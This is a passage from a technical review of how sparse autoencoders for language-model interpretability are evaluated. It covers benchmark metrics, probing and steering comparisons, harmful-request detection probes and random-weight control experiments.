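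Low sensitivity could also mean that the generated passages were poor imitations. To check this, human annotators compared 102 passages with real examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate their latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent.

Most latents in the million-latent SAE had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents with an autointerp score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. If one of those 23 were a latent for harmful requests, an auditor who relied on it would miss at least four in five of the requests it seemed to cover. The correlation between sensitivity and autointerp score was only 0.24.

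These figures cover only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled latents, so the sensitivity of most of the dictionary is unknown. The team dropped latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages from 2 million tokens, and latents that stopped firing when the passages were cut short.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with width in all seven SAEBench architectures, including Matryoshka. Autointerp scores rose with width in the same collection, so a researcher who looked only at autointerp would miss the decline. Absorption is one likely cause of the drop in sensitivity.

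Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, test whether a latent survives a change of wording. If $A_i(x)=1$ means that latent $i$ fires on text $x$, and $x'$ is a paraphrase of $x$, its sensitivity is

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; \Pr\left[A_i(x')=1\right]$$

The team trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using every combination of three widths and three values of $k$, with three training runs for each. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked by hand that the meaning had stayed the same. They found the largest losses among rare latents, which they define as firing on 0.5% to 5% of activations:

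| Setting | Values | Average sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Width | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Raising $k$ made rare latents less reliable, while width had little effect. Over the same range of $k$, the squared error of the widest SAEs fell from 1.35 to 0.89, so the SAEs with less reliable rare latents would get better reconstruction scores.

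The proposed explanation is that a latent just above the TopK cutoff drops out if a paraphrase slightly changes the order of the encoder outputs. Data from Huang and colleagues fit this well. They sorted active latents into eight groups by distance from the cutoff, and the closest group dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the farthest. They then added a training term that takes the latents active on the original text and keeps them ranked above their nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, but it didn't help on Gemma-2-9B.

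Tian and colleagues found nearly the reverse: sensitivity rose with L0 and fell with width. Both results may be right, because the tests differ. A paraphrase changes the words, so a latent for a particular word should stop firing, whereas Tian and colleagues' generated passages can keep the word. Huang and colleagues also average each text's activations into a single vector before encoding it, although SAEs normally encode one token at a time. About three quarters of the live latents in their widest SAEs fire too rarely to be included in the results. It would be premature to choose an L0 based on either study.

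### Tests without a written description

Some latents may follow a pattern that people recognise but cannot put into a short phrase. Paulo and Belrose therefore count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell text on which it fires from text on which it does not. In their main test, intruder detection, an evaluator is given five short passages. The latent fires with similar strength on four of them, and only other latents fire on the fifth, the intruder. The evaluator has to pick the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

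The two researchers did the task themselves for 105 latents from SAEs on a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents much as the researchers did, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and usually gave lower scores, so it probably wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see.

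A variation tests whether the strength of a latent's activation is meaningful. All five passages activate the latent, but one does so within a different range of strengths, and the evaluator has to identify it. If the latent represented a simple yes-or-no property, the evaluator could only guess, and would be right about 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak activation among four very strong ones 51% of the time, so a description based on strong activations may not fit the weak ones.

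Paulo and Belrose also compared the standard autointerp scores with the human intruder scores. The correlation was 0.77 for fuzzing but only 0.48 for detection, the type SAEBench uses. One possible reason is that fuzzing and the intruder test both mark tokens, while detection does not. The choice of autointerp test can therefore change which latents look good, though the comparison doesn't prove that detection is the worse test.

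Their alternative, which needs less compute, replaces the judge with a small embedding model that turns each passage into a vector. A latent scores well if passages that activate it lie closer to one another than to passages that don't. The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human scores after the team fine-tuned the embedding model for the task, compared with 0.42 without fine-tuning.

Intruder detection, like a balanced autointerp test, may not distinguish narrow latents from broad ones. The intruder usually has nothing to do with the other passages, so a latent for "don't stop" and a latent for every use of "stop" could both get perfect scores.

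### Words with several meanings

A word with several meanings provides a harder comparison, because the token stays the same while the meaning changes. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning, as in an open "space" in the jungle and the "space" between someone's teeth. In the other half it has different meanings, as when one sentence is about astronauts in outer "space". For each pair, the test checks whether the latent with the highest activation on the word is the same in both sentences if the meaning is the same, and different if the meaning differs.

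Recall here is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top latent, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top latents. Either is easy to maximise alone. An SAE with random activations almost always has different top latents for a pair, so its specificity is near 1. An SAE that always had the same top latent for a word would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. Minegishi and colleagues therefore recommend considering all the measures together.

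On GPT-2 small, ReLU SAEs had the best F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. This roughly reverses their usual order on reconstruction. However, the TopK SAEs had a $k$ of 96 to 384, and recall improved as $k$ fell, so a lower $k$ might have changed the ranking.

The test is also limited by using only the top latent, as the paper acknowledges. A good SAE might have one latent for the token "space" and another for astronomy. If the token latent had the higher activation in both sentences, the test would count this as an error even though the SAE had separated the two meanings.

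### Interpretability and steering

Researchers also use latents for steering, in which they add a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream to push the model's output towards a concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher autointerp scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity. For 100 latents per SAE, they steered the model's answers to ordinary instructions, and a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any one scores 0 overall.

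They then computed Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Sparsity may account for part of this modest link. Among SAEs with a similar L0, the average correlation was 0.165, and its interval included zero. The link was clearest at an L0 of about 50, where the correlation was 0.54, and it disappeared at an L0 of 520 and above.

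The weak link between autointerp and steering scores makes sense because autointerp tests where a latent fires, which the encoder determines, while steering uses only the decoder direction. A latent can therefore have an accurate description even if its decoder direction has little effect on the output. This also helps explain how Korznikov and colleagues got nearly normal autointerp scores from SAEs with parts held at random values.

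Wang and colleagues also tried choosing latents by how much amplifying each one changes the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by about 53% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among the SAEs' best steering latents, the correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to about zero. A high autointerp score is therefore little help in finding a latent for steering, and it is better to test a latent's effect on the output directly.

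## Scores for detecting and changing chosen concepts

In autointerp, researchers start from a latent and look for a description that fits it. They can also start from a concept, collect labelled examples, such as texts in French and texts in other languages, and look for latents that distinguish the two groups. They can then use those latents to detect the concept in new text, or change the latents' values and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. SAEBench uses this approach in its tests of sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and unlearning. Because these tests have correct answers, researchers can also use them to test methods that don't use an SAE.

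### Sparse probing

An ordinary probe for Gemma-2-2B can use all 2,304 entries of the activation vector, while a sparse probe on an SAE can use only $k$ latents, often just one. Karvonen and colleagues train one in four steps:

1. Take 4,000 labelled texts for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. Encode every token with the SAE and average each latent's activation over the text.
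2. Compare each latent's average on the "yes" texts with its average on the "no" texts, and keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences.
3. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on these $k$ numbers.
4. Measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

SAEBench has 35 such questions from five datasets. They cover professions in biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, languages in parliamentary proceedings, programming languages on GitHub, and news topics.

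If a single latent separates texts that involve a concept from texts that don't, researchers take this as evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept. But the latent may be responding to something else that differs between the two groups in that dataset. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a latent that distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5.) The latent fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation, and in that dataset AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human texts in a space.

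Probes can also answer many of SAEBench's questions using little of what the language model learned in training. When Karvonen and colleagues trained ordinary probes on Pythia-1B with random, untrained weights, they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 94% on the trained model. Sparse probing scores fall in a narrow range across architectures, widths and L0 values, so they are of limited use for ranking SAEs. Every SAE beat a probe on $k$ entries of the residual stream, which scored 0.65, but that baseline is easy to beat because single entries have no particular reason to match a concept.

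The newer version, sae-probes, uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. It reads only the last token of each text and reports AUC. Some of its tasks are much harder, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. With so many datasets, the average depends less on any one of them, but shortcuts remain possible, since the AI-text dataset with the full stops is still included.

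### RAVEL

Sparse probing shows only that a latent and a label are correlated. RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests how changing latents affects the model's answers.

To make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, the researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies some of Tokyo's latent values over those of Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the residual stream. An on-off mask, trained on 7,000 examples, determines which latents to copy. When the model then completes sentences about Paris, it should ideally give Japan as the country but still say that people in Paris speak French.

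The test covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. The final score is the average of a cause score, which measures how often the chosen attribute changes as intended, and an isolation score, which measures how often the other attributes stay the same. An intervention that did nothing would get a perfect isolation score but no cause score, for an average of about 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is only about 0.1 better than doing nothing. To estimate a practical upper limit, Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method with more adjustable parameters, which scored 0.87.

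A high score is meant to show that the SAE keeps these attributes in separate latents. However, the mask may account for part of the score, since it learns from labelled examples and can combine latents that mean little individually. Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few key latents can alter the model's answer even when the concept is spread over many more. RAVEL scores were best at L0 values above 400, well outside the range that researchers usually find most interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs have to pack several concepts into each active latent. The mask may also work better when it has more active latents to choose from.

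### Spurious correlation removal

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is much faster to run than RAVEL because it edits the input to a probe rather than the model's own computation. Karvonen and colleagues first train a probe to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The probe learns to rely on gender as well as profession, so it makes many mistakes on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses.

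They then train another probe to recognise gender, find the latents that contribute most to it, and set those latents to zero. If the latents carry gender and nothing about profession, the biased probe should now do better on the balanced set. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

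Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If the ablation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.82 and the directly trained probe reaches 0.94, the score is 0.5. The main results use 20 latents, few enough for a person to inspect.

Setting latents to zero is a stricter test than changing a few of them, because the probe can still use any gender information in the remaining latents. A high score therefore suggests that a small group of latents holds most of the gender information that the biased probe used. However, the score counts only accuracy on profession, so it would not fall if zeroing the 20 latents also removed information about age or nationality.

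A low score is also ambiguous. The team adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back to the edited activation before applying the probe. Any gender information the SAE failed to capture is in that error, so ablation cannot remove it.

### Targeted probe perturbation

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only a set of classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, whereas SCR needs a dataset with two labels that can be made to correlate. Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for each class and find the latents that contribute most to it. They ablate one class's latents at a time and measure the accuracy of all the probes.

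Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after ablating the latents for class $i$. Written in terms of drops in accuracy, the score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If ablating the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.30 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.02 on average, and the same holds for the other classes, the score is 0.28.

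A high score shows that the probes for different classes depend on different latents, but those latents need not represent professions. If the dentist probe relied on a latent for the word "dental", ablating that latent would lower only that probe's accuracy, and the SAE would score well for having separate latents for separate words. SAEs trained on the untrained Pythia-1B got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the finished model. Karvonen and colleagues caution against comparing TPP across models, because probes on the untrained model start from a lower accuracy. But an untrained model has no learned concept of a dentist, so an SAE can get a good TPP score without finding one.

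### Unlearning

To remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model, Karvonen and colleagues compare how often each latent fires on texts about hazardous biology and on Wikipedia. They discard latents that fire too often on Wikipedia, keep the 10 or 20 that fire most often on the biology texts, and set each one to a negative value whenever it would have fired.

The model then answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, US history, geography, computer science and human aging. The test uses only questions that the original model answers correctly regardless of the order of the options. For each SAE, the team tries 16 combinations of settings, discards any that reduce accuracy on the other four subjects below 99%, and reports the lowest accuracy on hazardous biology among the rest.

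This is supposed to show that the SAE has isolated the dangerous knowledge. None of the four other subjects is ordinary biology, though, so latents that fire on all biology texts could score very well while making the model useless to a biology student. The model might also fail because large negative values disrupt its processing of these texts, even though it still has the knowledge.

The score also depends heavily on the language model and the layer. Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge to be tested on only one of the available unlearning test sets. At the last layers tested in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SAEs of every width scored close to zero.

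### How seven architectures compare

Karvonen and colleagues trained the more than 200 SAEs in SAEBench on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They used the same data in the same order for every SAE, so differences in training data can't explain the results.

For Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight metrics (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) at an L0 of 40 to 200, even though TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed the activations better. On absorption and SCR, Matryoshka SAEs beat the others by 30% to 40%. ReLU SAEs trailed every other design on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

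As dictionaries grew, most architectures got worse at SCR while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved, which widened the gap between them. The team attributes this to feature splitting, in which a wide SAE replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. Twenty latents would then cover less of a broad concept such as gender. Matryoshka SAEs are less prone to this because their small inner dictionaries favour broad latents.

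The five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs win partly reward the same property, because first letters, professions, genders, languages and countries are all broad concepts. The wins are good evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better at representing broad concepts, but they provide little evidence about rare or narrow ones.

In the study, the Matryoshka SAEs' lead often disappeared at an L0 above 200, where wide ReLU SAEs had the best single-latent probing scores. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics weakly. Kantamneni and colleagues later tested SAEs from the same collection on their own datasets. They found slightly better probing with newer architectures, of which Matryoshka was the newest, but the trend was not statistically significant.

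### SAE probes and ordinary probes

Even the best SAE may be a poor choice if a simpler method works better. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this for classification, using Gemma-2-9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs. Their baselines were logistic regression on the full activation vector and four other standard classifiers.

They expected SAEs to help most when the training data were poor, because a classifier that uses only a few latents should fit less noise if those latents match concepts. The team therefore tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, sets with 5% to 95% positive examples, and sets with up to half the labels flipped at random. They also trained probes on normal data and tested them on altered text, such as translations.

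With so many SAEs available, one would probably beat the baselines on the test data by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method using validation data and only then looked at its test result. They tested whether including SAE probes among the options improved that result.

Adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options did not help. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUC would fall slightly. SAE probes also brought no average improvement at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. Noisy labels made the validation data unreliable too, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no benefit. On altered text, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

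A latent for the phrase "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences because it did not fire on the French phrase. An auditor who took the label "mentions of living rooms" literally would have expected the latent to work in both languages.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used every token of the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this by taking each latent's highest activation over all tokens. On 60 of their datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When the team added a baseline that learns how to weight the tokens, and let both methods choose between one token and many, SAE probes won 8.7% of the time. Much of the apparent advantage had come from giving the SAE probes more information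 than the baseline.

These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs as general-purpose classifiers. They are weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the model's features, because Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a perfect dictionary might only slightly outperform logistic regression. A companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, says it is reasonable to keep pursuing a more ambitious vision of SAEs, but that this is different from believing current SAEs are great.

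### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on a task with a direct safety use. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful requests, including jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's refusals).

The training set had 4,046 prompts. The main test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks not in the training data. The test also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous prompt in capital letters.

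| Probe | Training data | New prompts of the same kind | Different sources and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 1.0 | AUC above 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Fails to fit | Below the linear probe | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Fits | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The team had expected SAE probes to generalize better to unfamiliar prompts, not worse. They suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, so they trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap.

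Part of the problem was that the SAE missed some information. A linear probe that Smith and colleagues trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored only 0.002 below the normal linear probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 below it on unfamiliar ones. A small reconstruction error can therefore matter a lot for a particular concept.

Smith and colleagues are less sure about the rest of the gap. The SAE may have failed to learn the concepts that make up harmful intent, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would lack a convenient latent for it. Shortcuts in the data may also have latents, so restricting a probe to a few latents would not stop it from using those shortcuts. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and gave less priority to basic research on them, but kept them as a tool.

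### AxBench

Probing requires only detection, but *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both detection and steering, using 500 concepts at each of four layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Its concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training texts that expressed it, and the researchers added 72 that did not. The detection test also included hard cases in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

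A simple competitor was difference-in-means. It averages the activations $h^+$ on texts with the concept and the activations $h^-$ on texts without it, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \operatorname{mean}(h^+) - \operatorname{mean}(h^-)$$

The dot product of an activation with $w$ detects the concept, and adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations steers towards it. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction that told Gemma to include the concept. The steering score is the harmonic mean of a judge's three ratings, as in the study by Wang and colleagues. The results, averaged over the four layers, were:

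| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
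| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

For detection, choosing a latent by its results on the training texts rather than by its label raised the SAE's AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the SAE's deficit therefore came from inaccurate labels, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge, and the dictionary usually contained a latent that could detect the concept. This result is weaker support for the SAE than it seems, because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, so many of the concepts must be easy to recognise from vocabulary alone.

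Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering is clearer for the linear probe, which has one of the best scores for detection and one of the worst for steering.

Prompting clearly worked best for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, object that this baseline can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters if the purpose is to learn about the model's internal representations, but not if it is just to change the output.

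### Better latents and better dictionaries

Defenders of SAEs reply that researchers have been steering with the wrong latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores each latent on two possible roles, using the tokens that the latent's decoder direction would promote if the model turned that direction directly into a prediction. The input score is high if the latent fires on those tokens, and the output score is high if amplifying the latent makes the model produce them. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. The tests covered only Gemma 2 models and one latent at a time.

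Jørgensen and Hansen use this output score in a full selection procedure for Gemma-2-9B. They take posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users have tagged each post with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they calculate the share of each post's tokens on which it fires and check how well that share predicts each tag. They measure this with an F1 score adjusted to a standard tag frequency of 1 post in 1,000. For a tag that appears on 1% of posts, the adjustment makes each false positive count about ten times as much. This addresses the base-rate problem of ordinary autointerp tests.

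The procedure then drops latents with low output scores and keeps the 50 best latent-tag pairs. Steering with these latents brought the SAE close to LoRA on AxBench's scale, although it still trailed prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen found usable latents in both sparse and less sparse SAEs, whereas Wang and colleagues had found the link between interpretability and steering only at a low L0.

This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what some latents can do. But Wu and colleagues began with a list of concepts and needed a latent for each one, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which their SAE had a good latent, which makes a high average easier to achieve. Their result supports the claim that SAEs contain effective steering directions, but it doesn't show that a user who wants a particular concept will find a direction for it.

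Picking only the highest-scoring latent may also be a mistake. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, choosing latents only by how closely their activations track a behaviour does not give the best results. Latents whose directions are similar to that of a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well. If an SAE has split a concept into several such latents, it makes sense to steer with them too.

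Another reply is that the dictionaries themselves could be better. A standard encoder computes each latent from one weighted sum of the activation's entries. If two decoder directions overlap, one feature can make the other's latent look active, and a single weighted sum generally isn't enough to determine which feature is responsible. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation in which latents compete. Once one latent accounts for part of the activation, that part no longer counts as evidence for the others. The paper's training rule also compensates for the small number of updates that rare features otherwise receive.

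On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this method, called BeFOND, beat every SAE tested on both sae-probes and RAVEL. It kept improving as its dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the others levelled off. At the largest width, it matched the Gemma Scope SAEs on probing after about 6 million training tokens, while they used 8 billion. So at least some of the poor results come from how researchers have trained SAEs, not from the idea of a sparse dictionary. However, the evidence comes from the method's designers, who mainly compared it with other sparse dictionaries. BeFOND would also have to beat logistic regression to overturn the findings of Kantamneni and colleagues.

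In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues cited a growing number of negative results on downstream tasks as a reason to compare SAEs with random baselines.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Some researchers think all these comparisons fail to test what SAEs are for. A linear probe, difference-in-means and a prompt all require someone to name the concept first. An SAE learns its dictionary from unlabelled text, so it might reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. Tests on known concepts can't measure this ability, because nobody can label examples of a concept they don't yet know about.

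SAEs have helped researchers find flaws in datasets on a small scale. Before their main experiment, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated their harmful and harmless prompts. One of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded without detecting harm. The team removed this and other formatting differences from the data, which also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAE. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

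Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of one latent's apparent errors were labelling errors, where it fired on ungrammatical sentences that the dataset called grammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 CoLA sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression.

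But the team then found that ordinary probes could lead to the same discoveries. Sentences on which logistic regression disagreed with the CoLA labels were also mostly mislabelled. When they ran the logistic regression for the AI-text dataset over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which exposed the same shortcut as the SAE latent had. SAEs still have practical advantages, because Neuronpedia already describes many latents, and an SAE can divide a difference between two datasets into many parts, whereas a single probe gives only one direction.

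Each of these discoveries began with a labelled dataset and revealed something unexpected in the data. The case for discovery is strongest where no labels exist, such as when an auditor wants to know whether a model has an unexpected goal. These examples don't test that situation, so the defence is plausible but largely unproven.

The results on known concepts are still relevant to the search for unknown ones. Harmful intent can be read from Gemma's activations with almost no errors, yet no single latent captured it. An auditor searching the same dictionary for unknown concepts has to allow for similar gaps, without labelled examples to reveal them.

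### Who chooses the concepts

In every test in this section, the tester chooses the concepts, or at least the labelled data that supply them. This limits how much of an SAE the scores can cover. With one latent per question, SAEBench's 35 probing questions use at most 35 latents, about 0.05% of a dictionary of 65,536. The 113 datasets of sae-probes raise the maximum to 0.17%. TPP with ten classes and 20 latents per class uses at most 200 latents, or 0.3%. The rest of the dictionary could be much better or worse without affecting the results.

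These latents are far from a random sample, which could be informative even at this size. Researchers choose concepts that already have labels, and people tend to label things that are common, easy to define and useful to someone, such as the language of a document or the category of a product. Researchers then select the latents that fit those labels best. A good average score may therefore be weak evidence about a typical latent, and even weaker evidence about latents for deception or hidden goals, for which reliable labels are scarce.

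Choosing a concept to test also assumes that the language model represents it. When an SAE scores badly on professions in Pythia-160M, the SAE may be at fault, or the model may not represent professions clearly. A supervised probe helps to separate these cases, since a concept that the probe can't detect either is not a fair test of the SAE. It can't separate them completely, because a probe may succeed by combining many features, none of which is the concept that the tester had in mind.

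## Controls with random parts

A high score on any of these tests may have nothing to do with learning. On TPP, for example, SAEs trained on an untrained Pythia-1B outscored those trained on the finished model. Researchers can check for this with a null test, in which they replace trained parts with random ones and repeat the evaluation. If the original score is good evidence of learned features, the score should fall sharply.

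*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) frames this as a statistical test. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish.) The researcher computes a statistic $T$, such as an average autointerp score, for the real network. They then build $B$ null networks, which keep the architecture but lack the learned mechanism, and compute the same statistic $T_b$ for each. The usual p-value for such a test is

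$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

The paper suggests several kinds of null network, including one with all its weights randomised, one with a single block reinitialised and one from an early training checkpoint. With three null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, and reaching 0.05 requires 19 networks. Each network needs its own SAE, which can take hours to train, so the studies below use only a few null networks and mostly compare average scores.

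Researchers can randomise the language model to test whether a score depends on what that model learned, or randomise part of the SAE to test whether the score depends on what the SAE learned.

### SAEs on transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. They made the random versions in three ways:

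- They replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.
- They did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.
- They used Pythia's published weights from before the first training step.

Another version provided a lower bound. It kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

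The TopK SAEs had 64 latents per dimension and a $k$ of 32, and were trained on 100 million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and was then tested on them by fuzzing. On Pythia-6.9B, fuzzing scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the version with inconsistent embeddings scored close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random models. Loss recovered was not a useful comparison, because a random model's loss is very poor with or without an SAE.

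Random versions of the smallest models had relatively low autointerp scores, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference between trained and random weights.

### Latents that respond to a single token

The two kinds of model had similar scores but different latents. Two latents from a random Pythia-6.9B responded to a token regardless of its meaning. One fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the other fired on "Christian" in "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders".

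Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, across the examples where it fires most strongly, then

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there were more abstract. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise this way.

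Among latents from random models, those with higher entropy tended to have lower autointerp scores. Trained models also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, which fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. An average autointerp score does not show this difference, because a latent that fires on a single token is very easy to describe and predict.

Commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the result, gave much the same explanation. One wrote that the problem was how people evaluate SAEs, and expected SAE latents from random networks to look much worse on inspection. The thread also quotes a description of a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the latents responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "nature", and the researchers could not find descriptions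 that made much sense for the others.

It may seem odd that a random transformer has interpretable latents at all, but its input is already structured. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$. Multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_j a_j\,(Wf_j)$$

This is still a sparse sum with the same strengths, although the directions have changed. A real transformer also has nonlinear steps, and toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that these may make the data look even sparser. Heap and colleagues do not settle whether random transformers mainly preserve structure in the text or add new structure.

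An SAE on a random transformer may therefore describe the activations correctly, since they carry the identity of each token. A high autointerp score is misleading only when someone takes it as evidence of a learned computation. Heap and colleagues draw this conclusion but do not claim that SAEs miss what a trained transformer adds.

### Scores that separate trained from random models

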